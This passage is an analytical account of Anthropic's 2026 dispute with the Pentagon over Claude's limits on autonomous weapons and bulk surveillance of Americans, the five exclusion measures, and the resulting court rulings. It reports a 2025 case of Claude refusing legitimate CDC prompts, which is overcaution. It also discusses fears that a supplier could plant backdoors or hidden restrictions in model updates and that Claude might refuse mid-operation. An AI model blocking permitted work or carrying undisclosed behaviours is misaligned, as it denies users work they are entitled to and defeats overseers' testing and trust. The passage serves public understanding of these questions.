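By mid-February the two men were arguing over wording. Amodei began an email on 15 February by suggesting that some of Anthropic's intent had "gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language" (Internal Tech Emails, *Anthropic and Dario Amodei*, 2026).

On 24 February Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth. By Heck's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but added that the Pentagon had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. A person familiar with the meeting told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that its tone was cordial. Google, one of those other vendors, owns at least 10 per cent of Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026).

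Hegseth ended the meeting by giving Anthropic until about 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses", or he would designate it a supply chain risk. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the second implied that the military needed Claude, which the first would treat as too dangerous to keep.

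The Pentagon sent new contract language shortly before the deadline. Anthropic said the new language made "virtually no progress" on either restriction, according to O'Brien (2026) in *Former General sees Pentagon painting 'bullseye' on Anthropic*. Amodei wrote to Michael that the draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines". On 26 February he publicly refused, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide what the Pentagon wanted. Michael then called him a "liar" with a "God complex" on X, Fortune (2026) reported.

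The last dispute, narrower than the public argument, was over unclassified commercial data on Americans, including their locations and web browsing. People briefed on the talks told the New York Times that the Pentagon wanted to be able to collect and analyse this data in bulk. Anthropic would let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under the main foreign intelligence statute, but it wanted a legally binding promise that the Pentagon would not use the model on the commercial data. Michael asked to speak to Amodei, who was not on the call, but Anthropic's executives refused. Shortly afterwards Hegseth said the talks were over. In a staff memo that soon leaked, Amodei similarly wrote that near the end the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data".

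These accounts come from Anthropic's chief executive and from unnamed people. If they are right, the two sides nearly agreed on weapons but split over purchased data. Michael, though, has emphasised autonomous weapons in his public account.

### Talks after the exclusion

Trump and Hegseth announced Anthropic's exclusion on the afternoon of 27 February, but negotiations continued. In early March, Gizmodo relayed a Financial Times report that Amodei and Michael were talking again. On the morning of 4 March, Michael thanked Amodei for a quick redraft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." He attached what appears to be updated contract language and added that he was running out of time.

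At 8:48 that evening Anthropic received Hegseth's letter designating it a supply chain risk. The letter was dated the previous day, so Hegseth had signed the designation before Michael wrote that a deal was near. Michael may have hoped that a signed contract would let Hegseth withdraw it, or he may not have known how far the paperwork had gone. Either way, as the district court noted, the email is hard to reconcile with his description of Anthropic two days earlier as a hostile company and an unacceptable risk.

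On 5 March, Amodei (2026) confirmed the letter in *Where things stand with the Department of War* and wrote that Anthropic saw no choice but to challenge it in court. The emails in the court's file end on 4 March.

### Whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets

In its statement of 26 February, Anthropic accepted that autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence. But it objected that today's most advanced models "are simply not reliable enough" to power them, and that such weapons cannot exercise the judgment that trained troops do. The company offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve reliability, and says the Pentagon did not accept.

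Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who used to lead the Pentagon's AI work, agreed that language models are not ready for this. His view carries weight because he was on the government's side of a similar dispute in 2018, when Google employees objected to a military AI project. OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026) quotes his warning that in an attack on Anthropic "everyone loses in the end".

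Most of the evidence for unreliability is general. Anthropic told the court that it had never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, so it cannot say how often Claude would pick the wrong target. The lack of testing does support a temporary ban, because anyone who wants to put a model in charge of a weapon should first show that the model works.

The Pentagon's existing rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, was issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The directive does not ban these weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They need not approve each shot. A commander who decides where to release a weapon, for how long and against what kind of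 target may satisfy this requirement.

The directive also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, once before development and once before the military fields them. Michael's office takes part in the first review. Some defensive systems, such as those that protect a base from incoming rockets, are exempt from these reviews if a person supervises them. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

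No US statute prohibits autonomous weapons in general. The laws of war apply to them as to any other weapon, so an attack must distinguish fighters from civilians and not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage. A drone that followed those rules and passed both reviews would be lawful even if it picked its own targets, but Anthropic's terms would prohibit using Claude in it.

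A Pentagon spokesman said during the February standoff that the military did not want AI to develop weapons that "operate without human involvement". Anthropic's supporters asked why the Pentagon wouldn't write that restriction into the contract. One answer is that "human involvement" is a looser standard than Anthropic's and could count a commander's release of a drone as involvement. Michael gave another in a March podcast interview. According to Fine Day Radio, he argued that a list of permitted exceptions would not work because the military could not foresee everything it might need AI to do over the next 20 years. He had in mind Golden Dome, the planned missile shield, where people may have too little time to decide.

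Michael is right that a list written in 2026 will go out of date, but a contract can be amended, and Anthropic's award ran for only two years. The directive is a better argument against Anthropic's position, because its testing rules should keep an unreliable model out of a weapon without the supplier's help. That protection depends on the officials who apply the directive, and because it is internal policy, a secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

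Anthropic also considered and rejected a technical compromise under which Claude would run only in the cloud and never on the weapon itself. The Decoder explains that a model in a Virginia data centre can direct a drone over a network, and that the Pentagon is working to bring its cloud computing closer to the battlefield. OpenAI later presented the same cloud-only arrangement as a safeguard in its own agreement.

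### Lawful data and what AI can do with it

The surveillance argument does not depend on Claude making mistakes. It gets stronger as models improve, whereas the reliability argument gets weaker.

US surveillance law mostly regulates how the government obtains information. The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches, and investigators generally need a warrant to enter a home or read private messages. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), the government needs an order from a special court to wiretap somebody in the United States for intelligence purposes. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, lets the government target foreigners abroad without individual orders, and the government also collects Americans' messages to those foreigners. Executive Order 12333 governs most other intelligence gathering, and a Pentagon manual turns the order into rules for handling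 information about Americans.

None of this clearly stops an agency from buying data. Phone apps collect users' locations and pass them to brokers, who sell them. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police need a warrant to obtain a week of a person's location records from a phone company, but the case did not involve purchased data. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think the ruling covered data it buys. It had searched purchased location data from phones in the United States five times in two and a half years.

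The worry about mass surveillance is what happens when searching takes little effort, since five searches hardly qualify. In a passage quoted in Parwaz Radio's *Tech giant Anthropic vs Pentagon*, Amodei wrote that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and that powerful AI can assemble them into a comprehensive picture of a person's life.

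A lawful use of Claude could break Anthropic's terms. Suppose a defence intelligence office suspects a foreign spy service of recruiting sailors at a naval base. It buys a month of location data covering a million phones in the surrounding city. The data contain no names, so the office asks Claude to work out where each phone is at night, which usually identifies its owner. Claude also notes where each owner works and whom they regularly meet, and ranks the million owners by how closely their movements resemble those of a recruited sailor.

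Government lawyers could plausibly approve every step. The office bought the data on the open market, catching spies is part of its job, and nobody intercepted a message. It would have to be careful about churches and political meetings, because the Privacy Act of 1974 restricts records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights. A cautious lawyer might also object that the Pentagon's own rules discourage gathering more about Americans than the task requires. No statute plainly forbids the project, but Anthropic's terms do, because Claude would be profiling a million Americans, nearly all of them under no suspicion.

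An analyst who spent an hour on each of a million phones would need about 480 working years. Until recently, the time this took protected people's privacy even without legislation from Congress. A model could do the work in days, and if it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of innocent people, about 10,000 of them would become suspects. Amodei made a related point in his January essay, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, that an AI reading billions of conversations could "detect pockets of disloyalty forming".

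The Pentagon said publicly that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which its spokesman called illegal. That resolves the disagreement only if "mass surveillance" means surveillance that is already illegal. Amodei told Michael that some domestic surveillance is lawful, and the reported argument over commercial data was about that lawful kind.

A better answer for the Pentagon is that Congress knows about these purchases and has not stopped them. In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have barred intelligence and law enforcement agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The Senate never passed it. On this view, Anthropic wanted to impose by contract a rule that had failed to get through Congress. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the bill would have applied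 whichever supplier the government used, while Anthropic's restriction applied only to Claude.

### Who decides

The Pentagon objected less to the content of the restrictions than to who had written them. Voters choose the president and the Senate confirms the secretary of defense, but Amodei was not elected. Fortune (2026) quotes Michael as arguing that a company could not sell AI to the department and then refuse to "let it do Department of War things". A senior official told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the military would be responsible for using the tools legally. Hegseth went further on 27 February, accusing Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

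Taken literally, the accusation is wrong. Once Claude is running on a classified network, Anthropic cannot change it or switch it off. The company had publicly accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and the district court found no evidence that it had sought a role in operations beyond the usage policy.

The worry remains, because a contract can constrain an operation even if the supplier can't switch the model off. To keep its promises, the Pentagon would have to forgo any use it had agreed to avoid or ask for an exception, which is roughly the phone call Michael described. Anthropic's training also stays with the model, so Claude could refuse a request in the middle of an operation, although the Pentagon has a chance to find such refusals when it tests the model before approving it.

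Anthropic also replied that the Pentagon could buy from another company, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military switch. In the long run this is a good answer, because a supplier has no veto over a customer who can leave. It was weaker in February 2026, when other companies' models were not yet ready to take over Claude's classified work. But the Pentagon was in that position because it had relied on one model, and the obvious remedy was to add a second supplier, which it was already arranging.

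Judges have since disagreed about what to infer from the refusal. The California court found no reason in it to think Anthropic would sabotage its product, but the appeals court in Washington ruled on 25 September that Hegseth had acted reasonably in finding a supply chain risk, according to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026).

### Bills in Congress

Members of both parties criticised the Pentagon's handling of the dispute in February. Some Democrats then tried to write limits like Anthropic's into law, which would also answer the objection that a company should not set them. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat and former CIA analyst, introduced the AI Guardrails Act. It would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation and from using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or launch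 nuclear weapons. These limits would apply to every supplier's models, including Gemini and ChatGPT. Republicans controlled both chambers, so the bill needed Republican votes to pass.

Congress had already taken a smaller step on weapons in the defence bill for 2024, which required the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09. The committees would learn if a secretary loosened the directive's rules on human judgment, but the secretary would not need their consent.

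## How the government excluded Anthropic

Officials took five separate measures to exclude Anthropic between 27 February and early March 2026, though news reports tended to describe them as a single decision. The measures differed in who had to obey them and how much they prohibited, so a contractor had to check each one to know whether it could still use Claude. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California blocked three of them, under separate headings, in her *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026). A fourth was outside the court's jurisdiction.

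### The two posts of 27 February

Trump announced his order on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m., about an hour before Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic. He directed every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using the company's technology and wrote that the government would never do business with it again. Agencies that already used Claude, such as the Pentagon, got six months to phase it out. He threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during that period. He cited no law. Because he addressed the order to agencies, it did not directly require anything of private companies.

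Agencies began to comply within hours, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The General Services Administration removed Claude from USAi, its AI service for other agencies, and State Department officials told staff to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, issued stop-work orders. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates mortgage companies, also dropped Claude, a decision that is harder to explain as a security precaution.

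Hegseth posted on X a little over an hour after Trump. He directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Lawyers call this kind of ban a secondary boycott because it penalises third parties for dealing with the target. The ban was by far the broadest of the five measures. Taken literally, it covered Google and Amazon, two large Anthropic shareholders that also work for the Pentagon.

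Government lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for the boycott. But he never withdrew the post, and in March a government lawyer had refused to agree to an injunction against it. The concession also gave contractors limited reassurance, because the Pentagon chooses whom it hires and could quietly pass over a company that had kept its Claude subscription.

### The letters and the removal order

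Hegseth made the formal designations of 3 March in two letters. One invoked Section 3252 and the other FASCSA, whereas the posts did not name a legal power.

The Pentagon's chief information officer then issued a memorandum ordering the removal of Anthropic's products. The district court dates the memorandum to 5 March, while Anthropic's brief to the appeals court dates it to 6 March. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 180 days, until the start of September, to remove the products from all its systems and networks and from its lists of approved purchases. Officials also had to write the restriction into "all current and future contracts". By July the government gave 30 September as the completion date for the work.

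### Section 3252

Congress passed what is now Section 3252 in 2010, in the defence authorisation act for 2011. It worried that the information technology industry had become so international that a hostile supplier could slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" could "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system in order to spy on it or to disrupt or degrade it. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described these adversaries as foreign intelligence services, terrorists "or other hostile elements". An American company could fall under the last phrase, though it would be an unusual fit.

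Before excluding a supplier, the secretary of defense has to:

1. consult procurement officials;
2. find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available;
3. tell the relevant committees of Congress which milder measures he considered and why they would not do.

Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The law does not require the secretary to warn a supplier before excluding it. That makes sense if the supplier is a front for a foreign spy service, since a warning would help it hide evidence. Anthropic's objections were already public, but it got 30 days to appeal only after the ban had taken effect.

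Hegseth wrote that milder measures were unavailable but did not identify any he had considered. The obvious one was to end the contract. The government can terminate a contract "for convenience", simply because it no longer wants the work, and can negotiate with a main contractor to remove a subcontractor. Anthropic had already offered to help with the move. Government lawyers replied that ordinary procurement powers would not deal adequately with Anthropic as a subcontractor. This concern is reasonable, because Claude reached the military mainly through other companies' products, but Michael did not mention it in his memorandum justifying the designation.

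A Section 3252 designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from national security systems, including those built into weapons, whether the supplier sells directly or as a subcontractor. It does not cover other agencies or a contractor's private business. Anthropic challenged this designation in federal district court in California.

### FASCSA

Congress passed FASCSA in 2018 with three companies in mind: Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software with alleged ties to Russian intelligence, and Huawei and ZTE, Chinese manufacturers of telecommunications equipment.

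The definition of supply chain risk resembles the one in Section 3252 but is broader. It refers to "any person" instead of an adversary, and it covers software and information technology services in general. It also adds two ways of causing harm, to "extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. The word "manipulate" matters because a company that trains a model to refuse certain requests is arguably manipulating how it functions, even if it does so openly and means well. Anthropic reads the whole list as describing covert, hostile acts, given the companies that prompted the law. Frazier (2026) also argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that Congress's account of the threats is a better guide than a dictionary.

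FASCSA normally gives the supplier a chance to respond, which Section 3252 does not. The Pentagon's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer first make a joint recommendation that includes a risk assessment. The supplier then gets notice of the recommendation, usually with the information behind it, and has 30 days to reply. The secretary may act only after that, and must first make the same two written findings on necessity and milder measures.

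An exception allows the secretary to act first and complete the steps afterwards if an "urgent national security interest" requires it. Hegseth used this exception, so Anthropic had no chance to reply beforehand. Anthropic objects that there was no emergency, since the Pentagon had known about the two restrictions for more than a year and was going to keep using Claude for up to six months. The year of acceptance is stronger evidence for this than the six months of continued use, because the military could hardly remove its main classified model overnight even if it believed the danger was real.

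The law allows four kinds of exclusion, which together keep a supplier out of existing contracts, future contracts and subcontracts. Hegseth imposed all four on all of Anthropic's products. A designation can also lead to exclusion from the whole federal government, because FASCSA set up a council of agencies that can start that process. The law firm Wiley reported in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026) that the government had not issued a government-wide exclusion order by early April.

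As far as Anthropic knows, no secretary had designated a company under this section before. The only publicly known use of the wider act was against a Swiss company with Russian backing. A supplier has 60 days to challenge a designation under this section and must file in the federal appeals court in Washington, which is why Anthropic filed two lawsuits on the same day. With the cases in separate courts, one designation could be blocked while the other remained in force, as happened that spring.

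### Michael's memorandum

On Monday 2 March, Michael approved a four-page explanation of the government's reasons for the Section 3252 designation, which Hegseth had announced the previous Friday. Michael had also been the official negotiating with Anthropic. The regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael later told the court that his own office had taken over such assessments for AI after reorganisations in 2025.

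Michael wrote that Anthropic was seeking an "operational veto" by insisting on terms stricter than the law, and that it had also claimed a role in approving operations. He argued that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation", and that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour mid-operation if it felt someone had crossed its red lines. He wrote that Claude might also "drift", or get worse, as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors (secret ways to get in or to trigger a behaviour).

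His last reason was a lack of trust. He accused Anthropic of using the talks for its own publicity, becoming "increasingly hostile" through the press and questioning the use of Claude during active operations. He said each of these steps had increased the danger, turning a "potentially manageable" business negotiation into an unacceptable threat.

A supplier does not sabotage a system by stating the terms on which it will sell. Anthropic's refusal of the clause is therefore a security problem only if the company might secretly enforce its terms after losing the argument over them. That depends on whether it has the means to do so and whether it would use them.

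Government lawyers later cited one real case of the kind of failure they feared. In 2025 Claude refused some legitimate prompts from staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, which has more restrictions than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The case shows that safety restrictions can block legitimate work, and soldiers would have less time than epidemiologists to wait for a fix. But it is poor evidence of sabotage, because there is no sign that anyone at the agency thought the refusals were deliberate.

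### What Anthropic can change after deployment

Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public sector business, said in a sworn declaration that the company cannot alter or switch off a deployed model, and that the model does not change or degrade on its own. Claude Gov includes a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. To change how Claude behaves, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon then tests on tasks like its own before deciding whether to install it.

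The government offered no evidence against this account, and its case changed. On 17 March Michael was still telling the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk from updates.

*Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026), a live account of a July hearing, reports Justice Department lawyer James Harlow's argument that the Pentagon can take a rifle apart to check it but cannot do the same with an advanced AI model. He also argued that the military regularly needs new models, and that each one gives a supplier another chance to add an undisclosed restriction.

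This worry has some merit. Testers find only the behaviour that their prompts bring out, so a model that gave slightly worse advice in rare circumstances might well pass. But the same is true of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and the government accepted that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other. The government said the difference was that officials no longer trusted Anthropic.

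Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, replied that a real saboteur would have promised the Pentagon anything and then done the damage quietly. That answers the charge of sabotage well, but it is a weaker answer to the milder fear that Anthropic's staff would sincerely train their principles into the next model and regard the result as safety. Disclosure and better testing would address that fear, and the Pentagon would need both from every supplier.

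### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

On 24 February Hegseth had raised the Defense Production Act as his alternative to a designation, but he never tried to use it. The act lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and to fill them ahead of other customers' orders. It is unclear whether the act could have made Anthropic drop the two restrictions, since forcing a company to deliver a product it already sells is different from forcing it to change the terms or retrain the model.

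The government could consistently believe that Claude is essential and that its maker is untrustworthy, and depending on a supplier it distrusts is arguably the worst position to be in. But forcing the company to supply its models would then be a strange remedy. The government would get more models whose workings it could not inspect, from a company it suspected of tampering and had now given a new grievance.

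The two threats make more sense as pressure to sign the contract. Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic only if it refused "all lawful uses", which implies that accepting the clause by the deadline would have prevented the designation. This fits poorly with the government's later argument in court that Anthropic could secretly alter Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights", because if that is true, signing on 27 February would not have made the military any safer.

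### What each measure forbade a contractor

Suppose a company writes guidance software for a missile under a Pentagon contract. Its programmers use Claude to write some of the code, and another team uses it to serve commercial customers, such as airlines. The company pays for an ordinary business licence, and Anthropic is not its subcontractor.

| Measure | Code for the missile | Commercial accounts |
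|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Does not forbid it directly, because the order binds only agencies | Does not forbid it |
| Hegseth's directive | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| Section 3252 designation | Does not forbid it, according to the Justice Department | Does not forbid it |
| FASCSA designation | Forbids it | Does not forbid it |
| Chief information officer's order | Forbids it once the restriction is in the contract, within 180 days | Does not forbid it |

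Surprisingly, the Section 3252 designation might not stop a contractor from using Claude to write missile code. Wiley reports that the Justice Department told the California court in March that a contractor could use Claude under a general licence to write software even for a national security system. The designation would apply only if Anthropic were a formal subcontractor on the job. The Pentagon could still forbid such use, but only under some other power.

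The government had also designated Anthropic under FASCSA. In the same month, it told the appeals court that contractors "may not use" Anthropic's products while working on Pentagon contracts. The statement does not mention coding tools, so a lawyer might argue that they are still allowed, but a company with a missile contract would be unwise to rely on that argument. The Justice Department's lenient reading of the other law therefore gave contractors little protection while the FASCSA designation stood.

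On the evening of 27 February, this company could obey every measure only by cancelling Claude everywhere or giving up its military work. By early April, Hegseth's directive had been blocked, so the company could keep Claude for its airlines but had good reason to take it away from the missile team.

Code that Claude had already written was a harder problem. Trade associations for government contractors told the California court that their members had "no clear guidance" on products that already contained Claude-assisted work. The cautious choice for the missile company would be to find and rewrite that code, but few programmers record which lines a model suggested, and the work could cost far more than the subscription.

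### Effects on contractors and on Anthropic's business

Contractors began to pull back from Anthropic before they had the details. Several law firms advised clients to reconsider their dealings with the company, and the trade associations reported terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. That work was unrelated to the military, but Trump's order did cover the agency.

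Anthropic told the court that if all the measures stood, it would lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. It expected its total revenue for 2026 to fall by "multiple billions of dollars". The company was seeking an injunction, which gave it a reason to estimate high, but the government did not offer a lower figure.

Most of that predicted loss would have come from other companies deciding that Claude was not worth the trouble, and very little from the Pentagon itself. Anthropic says that Hegseth cancelled its 2025 agreement, which was worth up to $200 million over two years, at most a tenth of the predicted loss. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, also says that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but government lawyers argued in California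 that Anthropic's federal contracts were still in place.

The predicted losses do not seem to have happened. Government lawyers pointed to reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing, and to a rise in its valuation. Judge Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had by then blocked the widest measures. She was right that growth under an injunction cannot show what would have happened without one. But the FASCSA designation remained in force throughout, so the growth suggests that Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon's work, and the boycott was the more serious danger to the company.

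Most civilian agencies resumed working with Anthropic. The General Services Administration restored the company's products on 3 April, and in July Mongan told the court that most agencies were still working with it. He said that two had paused their contracts and that he knew of none that had cancelled since the injunction.

Some officials wanted to do more with Anthropic. On 7 April the company announced that it would make a new model, Mythos, available for defensive cybersecurity work, and ten days later Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. News outlets reported around that time that NASA and the National Security Agency were starting to use Mythos. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, which was then telling its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products.

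Military contractors got no such relief. The appeals court upheld the FASCSA designation in September, so the Pentagon could continue to bar Anthropic's products from its work, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widened what counts as a supply chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position. A software company that wants to limit how the Pentagon uses its product now has to consider whether it could lose more than the contract by asking.

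## What the courts decided

On 27 August Judge Lin in California ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, and found three of the five measures unlawful. Four weeks later the appeals court in Washington upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. The judgments concern different laws, so both apply. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but it may not order its contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic altogether.

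### Two lawsuits on one day

Anthropic had to split its challenge between two courts. Suppliers must contest a FASCSA designation directly in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic petitioned that court to review only the designation. Three judges decide such petitions, mainly from the agency's own records. Anthropic challenged everything else by suing the Pentagon and 17 other federal bodies in the Northern District of California.

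The company could argue its case more broadly in California. Lin could consider sworn statements on the constitutional claims, and she admitted Michael's "very close" email of 4 March, which the government had left out of its official file. The drawback of filing twice was that two sets of judges would look at the same events and might disagree.

Anthropic also sued before it had seen the government's reasons. According to its appeal brief, it received the written FASCSA determination on 19 March, ten days after filing suit.

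### The March injunction

On 26 March, Lin granted a preliminary injunction (a temporary order that holds things in place while a case continues) against Trump's order, Hegseth's directive and the Section 3252 designation. SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) quotes her as finding no support in the law for the "Orwellian notion" that officials could brand an American company a potential adversary in this way.

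The injunction restored the situation that existed before Trump's post of 27 February. The Pentagon did not have to use Claude, and it could move to other suppliers as long as it followed the ordinary rules. The government appealed on 2 April to the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, but did not ask for an emergency suspension of the injunction. This was surprising, because officials had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat. The most likely explanation is that the FASCSA designation was still in force, so the injunction had little effect on the Pentagon. Both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the Washington court ruled.

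### Retaliation for speech

By July the two sides had agreed that Lin could decide the case without a trial. Her 59-page ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California began with the First Amendment claim. A company that alleges retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the officials' response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The officials can still win by proving that they would have done the same thing even without the speech, not merely that they could have.

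The government's lawyers replied that the case involved no speech, only a negotiation over contract terms. Lin rejected this argument. The Supreme Court held in *Janus* (2018), a case about public-sector union fees, that bargaining with the government can raise matters of great public concern. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), it held that the First Amendment still applies when officials target a speaker's business relationships. Amodei had explained the two restrictions in an essay, a newspaper interview and a public statement, and Lin regarded this as a debate about how far the government should use advanced AI. The government's lawyers did not dispute that the measures would deter others from speaking.

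The remaining question was the government's motive. In a post on 27 February, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and of "corporate virtue-signaling". In a memorandum three days later, Michael complained that the company had "opted to publicly spat" with the Pentagon. The government's file did not mention a supply chain risk until after the dispute had reached the press, and the exclusion came the day after Amodei's public refusal. Lin also thought it made little sense to announce the punishment on social media before starting the formal process, unless the aim was to make an example of the company.

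Lin's reading of the word "strong-arm" is doubtful. Trump and Hegseth both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military, and she took this to mean public pressure because the private talks had been polite. But in the same sentence, Trump complained that the company wanted to make the Pentagon "obey their Terms of Service", which sounds more like anger at the contract terms than at the publicity.

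The government's main defence was that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause without saying so publicly. It argued that Amodei had spoken publicly about AI safety for years without reprisal, and that the Pentagon would probably not have kept negotiating after his statement if the statement were the offence. Lin answered that Anthropic had worked under the same restrictions for two years while officials praised it and cleared it for secret work. In her view, Michael was trying to close a deal in private while Hegseth and Trump punished the company in public, and the Pentagon's willingness to sign afterwards made the punishment look more like retaliation.

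The two years of praise are weaker evidence than she suggests, because Hegseth changed the Pentagon's policy in January. Restrictions that officials tolerated in 2025 violated a written instruction in 2026, which could explain their change of attitude even if Amodei had said nothing. The breadth of the measures is better evidence, because a secretary worried about a model in a weapons system has no reason to stop an airline software company from buying Claude.

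The breadth of the measures also determined which legal test applied. When the government acts as an employer or a customer, courts give it more freedom than when it regulates the public. They use the *Pickering* test, named after a 1968 case about a schoolteacher, to weigh the government's practical needs against the speaker's rights. Lin refused to apply the test because a customer who dislikes a supplier stops buying but does not order everyone else to stop too. The government's lawyer had conceded at the July hearing that the test does not cover actions beyond keeping or ending contracts. Lin added that the government would lose even under *Pickering*, since the measures went far beyond any risk it had identified.

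At the same hearing, Lin asked whether officials could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The lawyer would not answer yes or no. Lin quoted the exchange in her ruling to warn where the government's argument led.

### A hearing before the punishment

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to follow a fair procedure before it deprives anyone of liberty or property. Damage to reputation alone does not count as such a loss. Under the "stigma-plus" doctrine, the person must also lose something the law entitled them to. Lin's example was *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), in which officials had posted the names of people they considered excessive drinkers, and shops could no longer sell them alcohol. The government had officially labeled Anthropic a danger to the country, and the company had lost the right to compete for federal work.

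She then asked whether the company should have had a chance to respond beforehand. That depends on how likely a mistake was and how urgently the government had to act. The chance of a mistake was high, because Michael assumed in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, and the company could have corrected this if anyone had asked. As for urgency, the Pentagon decides when to install each new model. It had also audited its existing Anthropic technology for malicious changes, and its lawyers did not claim that the audit had found any.

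Warning the target of an order can sometimes defeat the order's purpose. For example, a suspected terrorist group that knows the government will freeze its accounts can move the money first. Lin saw no comparable danger in warning Anthropic. Secrecy did not justify the lack of warning either, since the government later filed its whole record on the public docket.

Lin's most useful precedent was a nine-day-old ruling from the Washington appeals court. In *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, decided on 18 August, that court held that the Pentagon, which had listed Hesai as a "Chinese military company", should have given it notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply. Lin found no principled way to distinguish the Section 3252 designation from that listing.

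### The definition of risk and the reasons given

Lin read Section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk as covering covert acts, which would not include a company openly stating its terms and offering to help its customer leave, however stubborn it may be. The government's remaining argument was that it had lost trust in Anthropic. Lin thought the limits in the law would mean nothing if distrust alone were enough, and she called that reading "breathtakingly broad".

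Lin also found that Hegseth had broken the law's procedural rules. His six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss milder measures, and the wrong official had assessed the risk. The government argued that these errors were harmless because Hegseth was committed to his decision. Lin replied that an error is harmless only if it clearly had no bearing on the result, and that even a determined official might change his mind if given better information.

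Lin's last ground was that the designation was arbitrary. The Administrative Procedure Act lets a court set aside an agency's decision if the reasons are implausible, contradict the evidence or are a pretext. Michael wrote the justification one working day after Hegseth announced the result. Government lawyers relied on *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Supreme Court allowed an official to start a review with a preferred outcome in mind. Lin noted that the agency in that case had spent six weeks on the review. The only older document supporting the designation was a vendor's report dated 26 February, two days after Hegseth's threat, and it contained no evidence of the risks he later cited.

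### What Anthropic lost in California

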